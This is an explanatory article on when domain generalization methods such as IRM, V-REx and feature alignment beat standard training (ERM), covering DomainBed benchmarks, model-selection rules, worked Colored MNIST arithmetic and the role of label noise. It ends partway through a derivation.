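# When domain generalization methods beat standard training, and what those wins assume

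## What does it mean for a domain generalization method to beat standard training?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a predictor on labeled data from several known sources so that it also works on a source absent from training. Each source, called a domain or sometimes an environment, has its own distribution of inputs and labels. A domain might be one hospital, one camera location or one drawing style. The problem matters in practice because a system trained on one hospital's scans often does badly at another hospital, and vision systems for cars perform worse when the light or weather changes.

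Researchers have proposed dozens of domain generalization methods since 2011. The natural baseline for all of them is standard training on the pooled training data. In controlled comparisons, the specialized methods rarely do much better than this baseline. Some do on some data, but how much those wins matter depends on what the experimenters measured and what resources each method had.

### The problem and the baseline

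Suppose there are $N$ training domains, and domain $d$ supplies $n_d$ examples, each an input $x$ with a label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. Standard training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss over all $n = n_1 + \dots + n_N$ examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

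This formula doesn't use the domain label, which records the domain each example came from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula that averages within each domain first and then across domains, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one. Benchmark code often has the same effect because it uses equal numbers of examples from each domain in every training step. Both versions are called ERM.

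A domain generalization method trains without any data from the test domain, not even unlabeled inputs. (If it may use unlabeled test inputs, the problem is domain adaptation, which is easier.) The designer therefore has to assume that something carries over from the training domains to the unseen one. Designers usually assume this is an invariant feature, a property of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training domains but may stop doing so, or even predict the wrong label, elsewhere.

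*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It fails on a cow on a beach because it learned to distinguish green landscapes from beige ones. The animal's shape is the invariant feature and the landscape is the spurious one. Now suppose that the cow pictures come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. Grass is an excellent predictor of "cow" in the pooled data, so using it lowers the average loss and ERM tends to keep it. The only evidence that grass is unreliable is the difference between the two percentages, and pooling the data discards that evidence.

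ERM fails more badly when the spurious correlation is stronger. The experiments in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) increased that correlation in the training data from none to perfect, on a task designed to be easy, and accuracy on shifted data fell steadily.

Beating standard training can also mean doing better in the worst case or doing better on average. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimize the largest risk over all the domains that could occur, while most benchmarks hold out each domain in turn and average the resulting accuracies. A method can improve the worst case while lowering the average, so if a paper reports only one, readers can't tell whether the method improved the other.

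### Two kinds of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) names and measures two separate ways in which the test domain can differ from the training domains.

Under correlation shift, the test data contain the same features as the training data, but some features relate differently to the label. For example, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand in the training data, but this pattern is reversed in the test data.

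Under diversity shift, the test data contain features or styles absent from the training data. For example, a model trained on photographs and paintings of cows and camels is tested on pencil sketches of them.

Ye and colleagues measure two kinds of shift in the features that do not determine the label. Features that occur in only the training data or only the test data count toward diversity shift. For features that occur in both, they add up how much the label probabilities given the feature differ between training and test, and the total is the correlation shift. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. On images of handwritten digits whose color predicted the label in training and the opposite label in the test, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0. When they left the link between color and label unchanged and turned the test digits blue, they estimated a correlation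 shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 0.93.

The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift matters because few methods help with both. Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 other algorithms on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No algorithm beat ERM consistently on both groups. Three scored above ERM on the first group and below it on the second, and two did the reverse. Those two led on the second group only because of their results on the colored digits. On the group's other two datasets, which are more realistic, they matched ERM within its margin of error.

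### The families of methods

Methods that aim to beat ERM fall into a handful of families. Invariance penalties add a term to the loss that grows when the model's risk, or the best classifier on top of its features, differs between training domains. Feature alignment trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in every training domain. Weight averaging combines several checkpoints or training runs into one network by averaging their parameters. Group reweighting gives some groups of examples more weight in the loss, usually those the model handles worst. A group here is a combination of class and spurious attribute, such as "cow on sand". Augmentation alters the training images, for instance by changing their colors, so that the altered property no longer helps to predict the label.

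These families of methods need different information. Penalties and alignment usually need domain labels. Reweighting in its usual form needs group labels, which someone has to assign to each example by inspecting the data. Augmentation needs a designer who can guess what will change. Weight averaging needs only more storage or more training runs.

### What DomainBed measured

By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty algorithms, using different networks, datasets and tuning habits. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and reran the comparison from scratch for nine algorithms (ERM and eight competitors) on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets consist of handwritten digits, colored in one and rotated in the other. The other five contain natural differences, such as photographs against cartoons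 and sketches, or wildlife cameras at different locations.

For each dataset, they hid one domain, trained on the others, and repeated this until every domain had served as the test. For each test domain, they tried 20 random draws of each algorithm's hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty). On every dataset except the digits, all algorithms used the same augmentation and started from the same ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

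That design leaves open which of the 20 candidates should represent the algorithm. In ordinary machine learning, one holds out some data that resemble the test data and picks the candidate that does best on them. Here nobody has such data, so any rule for choosing relies on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used three rules, which can be illustrated with a dataset that has domains A, B, C and D, where D is the test domain and each domain is split into a large and a small part.

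- Training-domain validation trains every candidate on the large parts of A, B and C and picks the one with the highest accuracy on their small parts. The rule assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each candidate three times, leaving out A, then B, then C, and scores it each time on the domain left out. The candidate with the best average score wins and trains again on all three. Here the assumption is that D comes from the same wider population of domains as A, B and C.
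- Oracle selection picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on the small part of D. That is using the test domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark. They limited the damage by allowing one look per candidate, after the last training step.

The first rule works poorly under correlation shift because it tends to select a classifier that sorts landscapes, which scores very well on held-out pictures from the same pastures and deserts. Ye and colleagues gave this as a reason for using oracle selection on two of their three correlation-shift datasets, so their results there depend on information that a real user would not have.

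Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a revised version under the same title at the ICLR conference, covering fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained models. Its figures differ somewhat from the first version's. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over all seven datasets, for ERM and for the best other algorithm under each rule.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | Best other, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Best other, 2021 |
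|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 69.2 |

In the 2020 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, no algorithm beat the average of standard training (ERM) by more than one point under any model selection rule. The 2021 version repeats that claim, but its own table contradicts it once, with CORAL, a feature alignment method, leading by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. The paper reports that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, although with only three repetitions a significance test can miss a modest real difference. Changing the selection rule moved ERM's own average by as much as 5.5 points, about three times the largest lead in the table.

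### How far the finding reaches

The DomainBed result is solid for what it covers, but an average over seven datasets can hide a large gain on one of them. A seven-point gain on one dataset, with no change on the others, raises the average by only one point. In six of the seven datasets, the domains differ mainly in how the images look. The relation between image and label changes across domains only in the colored digits, so a method made for correlation shift could win clearly there and barely change the average. This happened under oracle selection in the 2020 version, where an invariance penalty beat ERM by almost 12 points on the colored digits but by only 0.3 points overall.

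Competing methods also perform similarly to ERM partly because many of them become ERM, or something close to it, when a coefficient goes to zero. A good hyperparameter search will therefore often choose settings close to ERM when the method's own idea does not help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make this point and add that a claim like "algorithm X does not outperform ERM" can only hold for a stated setting.

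Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a single classifier can be right in every domain of the standard image benchmarks, since a dog is a dog in a photograph and in a painting. Pooling the data therefore does little harm. It should do more harm where the domains favor different classifiers, and results on other benchmarks partly support this. On *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark made to contain strong spurious correlations, ERM came last under DomainBed's tuning procedure, 7.3 points behind the best method on average. On the hospital data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), however, the specialized methods gained significantly only when the experimenters made an artificial correlation so extreme that ERM did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, those methods stayed far below what ERM achieved on data without the correlation.

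The most recent large comparison had a similar result. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and compared ERM with eight specialized methods under training-domain validation. They call the gains over ERM marginal, which seems too harsh given their own numbers. The best method beat ERM by about 5 points on kitchen activity recognition (64.9 against 59.8 with video and sound), by more than 8 on motor fault diagnosis (78.2 against 69.9), and by one point on sentiment analysis. But the method that did best on kitchen activities with video and sound came last on motor faults, below ERM, so someone choosing a method in advance could easily have chosen the wrong one.

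### When is a comparison fair?

How to interpret any reported win depends on whether the domain generalization method and standard training had the same starting network, tuning effort, labels and access to test data.

The choice of starting network can affect accuracy more than the choice of method does in the DomainBed table. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, and some of the earlier papers that their ERM overtook had used the smaller network. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photos and trained only its last layer. On Office-Home, a dataset of household objects in four styles, this reached 67.9%, while training the whole network reached 65.5%. With a network pretrained on unlabeled images, training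 only the last layer reached 43.4%, while training the whole network reached 57.3%. They conclude that much of the accuracy on such benchmarks comes from pretraining. If so, a method can beat ERM by changing the starting network less, even when both start from the same one.

Tuning effort is the easiest thing to get wrong, because researchers naturally spend more of it on their own method. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) instead improved the ERM baseline by training for longer, using the validation data for a final round of training, choosing better starting weights and averaging checkpoints. ERM's average on five DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2 to 68.9, above the 68.1 of the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. DiWA, which averages the weights of many training runs, had added 3.8 points to the old baseline but only 0.4 to the new one. This comparison is also uneven,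 because the older methods did not get the better starting weights, and ERM++ already contains some weight averaging, which leaves less for DiWA to add. Still, a gain of four points over a loosely tuned ERM is weak evidence for a new objective.

Methods can differ in the labels their users have to supply. If one method is trained with labels showing which pictures have a cow on sand and the other is not, the first may win because of those labels, and a simpler method with the same labels might do as well.

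Access to test data is harder to detect. Oracle selection uses test data openly, and a result that depends on it should be compared with an ERM baseline selected the same way. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can also use test data in a hidden way, by narrowing the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results and then running an apparently clean search inside that range. In their experiments, choosing hyperparameters on a single test domain raised average accuracy by between 0.07 and 1.26 points. Gains of this size matter because the leads in the DomainBed table are also small.

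A domain generalization method can beat standard training (ERM) for three reasons: its training objective is better, it used extra information that ERM lacked, or the ERM baseline was weak. Only a win of the first kind shows that the method itself improves generalization to new domains. Extra information can be well worth obtaining, but the method should then be compared with ERM plus the simplest use of the same information. A win over a weak baseline disappears once someone tunes ERM properly.

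## Why do invariance penalties win on colored digits?

On Colored MNIST, a dataset of colored handwritten digits, two invariance penalties beat standard training by about 50 percentage points, far more than any lead in the DomainBed averages. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset to make standard training fail. They set every correlation by hand, so simple arithmetic is enough to work out which rule each method should prefer.

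### How the dataset works

MNIST is a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with two training domains and one test domain. Each image goes through four steps:

1. The image gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 25%, this label flips. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
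3. The image gets a color code equal to the final label, except that the code flips with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.
4. Code 1 makes the digit red and code 0 makes it green.

Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% at test. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three. Color depends on the final label, so it also carries information about the random flips. In training, a 7 whose label flipped to 0 is usually green, like other images labeled 0, but its shape contains no information about the flip.

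| Rule | 90% domain | 80% domain | Training average | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from color | 90 | 80 | 85 | 10 |
| Guess from shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A network that minimizes average training loss will predict from color, which is ten points more accurate than shape on the pooled data. Adding shape does not change its predictions, because when the two features disagree, color is more likely to be right in both training domains. The best rule using both features therefore scores the same as color alone, 85% in training and 10% at test.

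In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and calculated the exact ERM solution under squared loss. The solution corresponds to 94% confidence when the two bits agree and 65% confidence in the label indicated by color when they disagree. In the test domain, this predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its squared loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best shape rule and 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

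Guarding against the worst training domain does not help either. The color rule is wrong 20% of the time in its worse domain and the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time, so a method that minimizes the largest training risk also picks color. It protects against mixtures of the training domains, where color would be right 80% to 90% of the time, but the test domain is far outside that range.

As with the cows on grass, color can be identified as an unreliable cue only from the difference between the training domains. Both penalties use that difference to increase the training loss of a model that relies on color.

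### The ideal problem: invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $R_d$ for the risk (the average loss) in training domain $d$. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training domain } d.$$

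The constraint requires a single classifier to be optimal, given the features, in every training domain. For the usual losses, this means that the average label for a given feature value must be the same in every domain where that value occurs. Color doesn't meet this condition because a red digit has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, while shape does because it matches the label with probability 0.75 in both.

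A representation that discards the whole image also satisfies the invariance condition, because the best guess is then the same constant in every domain. The sum of risks rules it out because the shape rule predicts better than a constant. IRM therefore searches for the most predictive features among those whose relation to the label stays fixed.

### The practical penalty, IRMv1

The ideal problem is hard to solve because checking each constraint requires a separate optimization inside the main one. One shortcut is to penalize the distance between the shared classifier and each domain's own best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on a small linear example and found that the penalty jumps at exactly the solution they wanted. This happens because, as the representation shrinks the spurious feature toward zero, each domain's best classifier gives that feature an ever larger weight.

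They settled on a penalty that measures how far the classifier is from optimal without computing the optimal one. Since the representation can absorb any rescaling of the classifier, they fixed the classifier to the number 1 and let the network $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{d} \Big[ R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w = 1}\, R_d(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

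The gradient measures how much the risk in domain $d$ would change if we multiplied all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1. A zero gradient means the outputs already have the right scale for that domain. Otherwise, the network is overconfident or underconfident there, and the penalty grows with the square of the gradient. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

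On colored digits the calculation is short. Suppose the network's output is the log-odds of label 1 (the logarithm of the probability of label 1 divided by that of label 0), and suppose it looks only at color, giving $+a$ for red and $-a$ for green. Let $p$ be the error rate of color in a domain. With the log loss that classifiers normally minimize, the risk after scaling by $w$ is

$$R(w) = (1-p)\ln\!\big(1+e^{-wa}\big) + p\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{wa}\big),$$

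and its slope at $w = 1$ is

$$a\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} - (1-p)\right).$$

Apart from $a = 0$, the slope is zero only when the model's confidence equals its true accuracy, which happens at $a = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. For color, this value is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the 90% domain and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the 80% domain, so no single nonzero $a$ makes both slopes zero. For shape, $p = 0.25$ in both domains, so $a = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ makes both slopes zero.

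The best color rule on the pooled data uses $a = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, which is too small for the 90% domain and too large for the 80% domain. The slopes in those domains are $-0.087$ and $+0.087$, and their squares add up to 0.015. The color rule's log loss, summed over the two domains, is 0.845, compared with 1.125 for the shape rule. The penalty outweighs that advantage once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

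The color rule with $a = 0$ has zero penalty, but it gives each label a probability of 0.5. Its log loss is 0.693 in each domain, compared with 0.562 for the shape rule. Under a heavy penalty, the shape rule therefore beats every rule that uses color alone.

Rules that use both shape and color need a separate check. Kamath and colleagues checked them for squared loss and found that, on these training domains, IRMv1 approaches the shape-only predictor as its penalty grows to infinity. They also found that in a nearby setting with fewer flipped labels, the predictor IRMv1 approaches relies on color more than ERM does.

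### The simpler penalty, V-REx

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty that needs no classifier scale at all. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{d} R_d(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_N(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The reasoning is that if a model's risk changes between training domains, it will probably change further in the same direction when the shift gets larger. A model with equal risks in all training domains should be less sensitive to such a shift.

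The arithmetic is easiest with error rates as the risk. Color has error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so its mean is 0.15 and its variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Shape has 0.25 twice, with a variance of zero. If the penalty is added to the mean error, shape wins when

$$0.15 + 0.0025\,\beta > 0.25, \qquad \text{that is, when } \beta > 40.$$

The published objective sums the risks instead of averaging them, which doubles the gap to 0.2 and the threshold to 80. With log loss and the pooled color rule above, the threshold for the sum is about 37.

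A real network can also mix the two features, so it does not switch from color to shape at a single penalty weight. Near the shape-only solution, a small reliance on color lowers the average loss in proportion to that reliance, but raises both penalties only in proportion to its square. The network therefore keeps some reliance on color at any finite weight, which is one reason to use weights far above the thresholds.

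V-REx often has to make the model worse in training domains where it was doing well. On colored digits, it gives up the 90% accuracy that color offers in one training domain to equalize risk across the domains. Krueger and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and anyone who judged by training accuracy would reject the resulting model.

### How the original experiments trained the networks

The network in the IRM experiment was small. Kamath and colleagues give its input as a 14 × 14 image with a red and a green channel. *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on another invariance penalty, lists the remaining settings: a three-layer fully connected network with 390 hidden units, the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of about 0.0005, and 501 training steps, each using all 25,000 images of a domain. The heavy penalty, with a weight of about 91,257, started at step 190. These odd values come from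 a random search over 50 combinations of settings.

Krueger and colleagues varied the step at which the heavy penalty began and found that both IRMv1 and V-REx depend strongly on this choice. If the penalty starts too early, the network has not yet learned any useful features, and the easiest way to satisfy the penalty is to give the same output for every image.

When the penalty starts too late, the network has begun to memorize individual training images, including those with flipped labels. Its training loss then approaches zero in both domains, the differences between the domains shrink, and the penalty has almost no effect. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM, trained long enough, lowers both penalties without including either in its objective, but still relies on color. They got the best test accuracy by raising the penalty weight just as memorization began, after roughly 100 passes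 through the data.

The tuning favored the penalty. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM experimenters picked the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across all domains, including the test domain, and chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRM settings for V-REx and changed only the penalty, so its settings had also been chosen using test data. They acknowledged this by striking through the affected results.

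*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still used oracle selection, which it describes as standard for this dataset. Its experiments trained IRM and V-REx for 600 steps, 400 of them with ordinary training, and tried penalty weights from 50 to 5,000.

### The size of the win

The table gives percent accuracy with standard deviations. The figures for ERM, IRM and the grayscale model come from Arjovsky and colleagues, who averaged ten runs. The other figures come from Krueger and colleagues.

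| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Minimize the worst training risk | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| IRM (IRMv1 penalty) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible shape rule | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

These results match the arithmetic well. ERM and the worst-case method both rely on color and fail. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is above the 85% that color and shape allow, so the network must have memorized some of the flipped labels. Compared with ERM, the two penalties lower training accuracy by about 16 points and raise test accuracy by about 50. V-REx's lead of 1.8 points over IRM is smaller than the spread between IRM's runs.

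ERM does far worse than chance here, so a coin toss would account for 33 points of the 50-point lead over it. The remaining 17 to 19 points, out of a possible 25, come from recognizing the digits when training with the penalties. That gain is real, but much smaller than the full lead.

IRM also kept some reliance on color. The grayscale model scores almost the same in training and at test, while IRM drops by about four points. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output in each domain, and found that the curves for IRM nearly coincide in the middle but diverge at extreme outputs. They suspect that too few images produce such outputs for IRM to estimate the difference between the domains and remove it.

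Ordinary training on images without color gets the best result in the table, so anyone who knew that color was the problem could have removed it and beaten both penalties. IRM and V-REx are useful when nobody knows which feature to remove, but they need domain labels and training domains across which the spurious correlation visibly varies.

This win seems to come from a mixture of the three possible reasons. The objective does what its designers intended, and Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in test loss when both ran with random settings. But the published figures also relied on tuning with test data, which was not done for ERM. The 25% of flipped labels helped too, because label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features, as Qiao and Low found in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024).

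### Later tests on the same principle

Krueger and colleagues made Colored MNIST harder by also changing which images are common in each training domain. They made three versions, varying the balance between low and high digits in the first, between particular digits in the second, and between two shades of each color in the third. V-REx beat IRM in all three.

To check that IRM had not just been given bad settings, they then tried 340 random combinations of settings for each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its trials on the three versions, so most settings still failed.

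A regression problem reverses the ranking. Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on data in which a variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$. A good predictor should use $X_1$ and ignore $X_2$, which corresponds to color. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on these data, it did well if the noise in $X_2$ varied between domains and badly if the noise in $Y$ varied. In one version with varying noise in $Y$, its mean squared error on the weights for $X_2$ was 19.2, against 0.10 for IRM.

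Their analysis of the one-dimensional case explains the failure. Let $Y = bX_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = cY + N_2$, and let the model predict $\alpha X_1 + \gamma X_2$. Its expected squared error is

$$\big(\alpha + b(\gamma c - 1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\gamma c - 1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_2^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$. If only $\sigma_2^2$ changes between domains, the error stays equal only when $\gamma = 0$, so the model ignores $X_2$ as it should. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, equal errors require $\gamma = 1/c$, and minimizing what remains gives $\alpha = 0$. V-REx then puts all its weight on the spurious variable.

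V-REx assumes that the right predictor is equally accurate in every training domain. Colored MNIST satisfies this by construction, because its labels are flipped at the same 25% rate in every domain. IRM only requires the average of $Y$ given the right features to be the same in every domain, so in regression it can tolerate some domains being noisier than others.

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, including some of the IRM researchers, turned the idea into six small linear problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021). Three basic problems each have five invariant and five spurious features, and three variants scramble the features with a random rotation. The spurious features are shuffled in the test data, so only a model that ignores them can reach the lowest error. The researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, not the test data.

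The first problem is a larger version of the regression above, and Aubin and colleagues describe it as a linear counterpart of Colored MNIST. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on this problem. In the least noisy of the three domains, its mean squared error was 0.20, compared with 1.62 for ERM and 0.05 for an oracle trained on data with the spurious features shuffled. An invariance penalty can therefore beat ERM without test-domain tuning, at least on linear data.

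The second problem imitates the cows and camels example that motivated IRM. IRMv1 failed on it, misclassifying between 42% and 50% of inputs, depending on the domain. This was slightly worse than ERM, while the oracle made no errors. The animal features are a hundred times weaker than the background features, so a model needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent is slow to find such weights. A penalty computed from training error can also be small for a model that relies on the background, if the background fits the training data well.

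In the third problem, the invariant feature separates the classes only narrowly, while the spurious features separate them widely but in a different direction in each domain. With three domains, IRMv1 did no better than ERM, at close to 50% error. With about six domains, one more than the number of spurious features, IRMv1 came close to the best possible result. This is because no boundary based on the spurious features alone could fit all the domains. Colored MNIST has a single spurious feature, so two training domains were enough.

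## Which properties of the colored-digit test does the win depend on?

On Colored MNIST, the lead of invariance penalties over ERM depends on choosing hyperparameters with test data, on a high rate of wrong labels, on training domains that clearly differ, and on a test domain where the link between color and label reverses. Photographs usually lack at least one of these properties, and two comparisons on photographs, from 2022 and 2024, found no clear lead.

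### Tuning on the test domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the colored-digit comparison in DomainBed. They tested on each of the three domains in turn, so DomainBed's figure for the dataset is an average over three problems, only one of which is the original. The table gives percent accuracy from the 2020 version and names each domain by how often color agrees with the label.

| Selection rule | Method | Test on 90% domain | Test on 80% domain | Test on 10% domain | Average |
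|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle selection | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

In two of the three problems, there is nothing for a penalty to fix. When the 80% domain is the test, the training data come from the 90% and 10% domains, so color agrees with the label exactly half the time in the pooled data and doesn't help predict it. When the 90% domain is the test, the pooled agreement is 45%, so color is almost as uninformative. ERM therefore learns shape in both cases and, except under leave-one-domain-out validation, comes close to the 75% accuracy that shape allows.

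IRM's lead under oracle selection comes entirely from the 10% domain, where it is 35 points. Averaged over three domains, the lead is 11.7 points. The original experiments found a lead of about 50 points on the 10% domain. IRM's accuracy there is similar in both studies (66.9 in the original, 65.2 in the later one), but ERM's rises from 17 to 30. So when both methods can be tuned on test data, IRM still wins, but its lead is nearly a third smaller.

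IRM's win disappears when the model is selected without test data. Some of IRM's 20 candidates have a weak penalty and others a strong one. On held-out images from the 90% and 80% domains, a candidate that relies on color scores about 85%, while one that relies on shape can score at most 75%. Training-domain validation therefore picks a candidate in which the penalty had little effect. With this selection method, all nine algorithms in the study scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed domain.

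Leave-one-domain-out validation also rewards the color rule, even though it scores each candidate on a domain it wasn't trained on. With the 10% domain as the test, each candidate trains on the 90% domain and is scored on the 80% domain, then the other way round, so the color rule again averages 85%. Each training run also has only one domain, which leaves the penalty no difference between domains to use.

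On the other two problems, the same rule is harmful. When the 90% domain is the test domain, a network trained only on the 80% domain learns color and scores about 10% on the 10% domain. A network trained only on the 10% domain learns the reversed color rule and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. A candidate that has learned nothing beats both with a score of 50%, which is probably why so many of the leave-one-domain-out scores are close to 50%.

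Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters. IRM is incomplete in this sense on colored digits, because only one of the three rules finds a good candidate, and that rule needs labeled images from the test domain. Anyone who has those images could also train on them.

### Noisy labels

A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong. Qiao and Low varied that share from 0 to 25%. They used a small convolutional network, DomainBed's hyperparameter search and a validation set from the test distribution. All methods had the same access to test data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the label noise. The table gives percent accuracy on the reversed domain.

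| Wrong labels | ERM | IRM | V-REx | IRM's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.7 | −0.3 |
| 5% | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 77.8 | 86.5 | 84.1 | 8.7 |
| 15% | 63.1 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 39.5 | 73.2 | 57.8 | 33.7 |

With clean labels, ERM classifies the digits almost perfectly even when the colors are reversed. At the two highest noise levels, IRM and V-REx both do much better than ERM, but IRM's results have standard errors of 7 and 9 points, so it is unclear which of the two is better there.

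Using domain labels is not enough to get this advantage. At 25% noise, CORAL, which aligns features across the training domains, scored 37.2%, and Fish, which aligns gradients across them, scored 37.7%. Neither did better than ERM. The invariance penalty Fishr scored 67.6%.

Part of the pattern follows from how often color and shape agree with the label. In the original construction, color is assigned based on the final label, after noise is added, so it agrees with that label 85% of the time in the pooled training data at any noise rate. Shape agrees with the label 100% of the time without noise and 75% of the time at 25% noise, so the two features are equally predictive at 15% noise. Above that rate, color predicts the training labels better than shape does, and a method that minimizes average loss should use it.

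Below 15% noise, shape is the better predictor, yet ERM trails IRM by almost nine points at 10% noise. A theorem by Qiao and Low suggests why. In the setting it covers, the invariant features are always at least as accurate as the spurious ones, so noise can do harm only because the training set is finite.

The theorem is about a linear classifier with many more input dimensions than training examples. Its inputs contain three kinds of features:

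- Invariant features predict the true label perfectly.
- Spurious features agree with the true label with probability $\gamma$.
- A very large number of random features have nothing to do with the label.

Noise then flips each label with probability $\eta$. The random features are useless on new data, but their pattern is different in every example, so the classifier can use them to memorize individual examples. This lets it fit all $n$ training labels whether it relies on invariant or spurious features. On data like these, gradient descent converges toward whichever of these solutions has the smallest weights.

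Memorizing one example adds a roughly fixed amount $C$ to the squared size of the weights. A classifier that uses the invariant features has to memorize only the mislabeled examples, about $n\eta$ of them. One that uses the spurious features has to memorize every example on which those features disagree with the noisy label, about $n\,(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta)$ of them. The second number is larger by $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. The spurious classifier therefore has the smaller weights overall when

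$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

Here $w_{\text{inv}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ are the weights the two classifiers put on the invariant and spurious features themselves. The left side is the extra weight the invariant features require. Qiao and Low assume it is not negative, since invariant features are usually harder to learn. The right side is what the invariant classifier saves by memorizing fewer examples.

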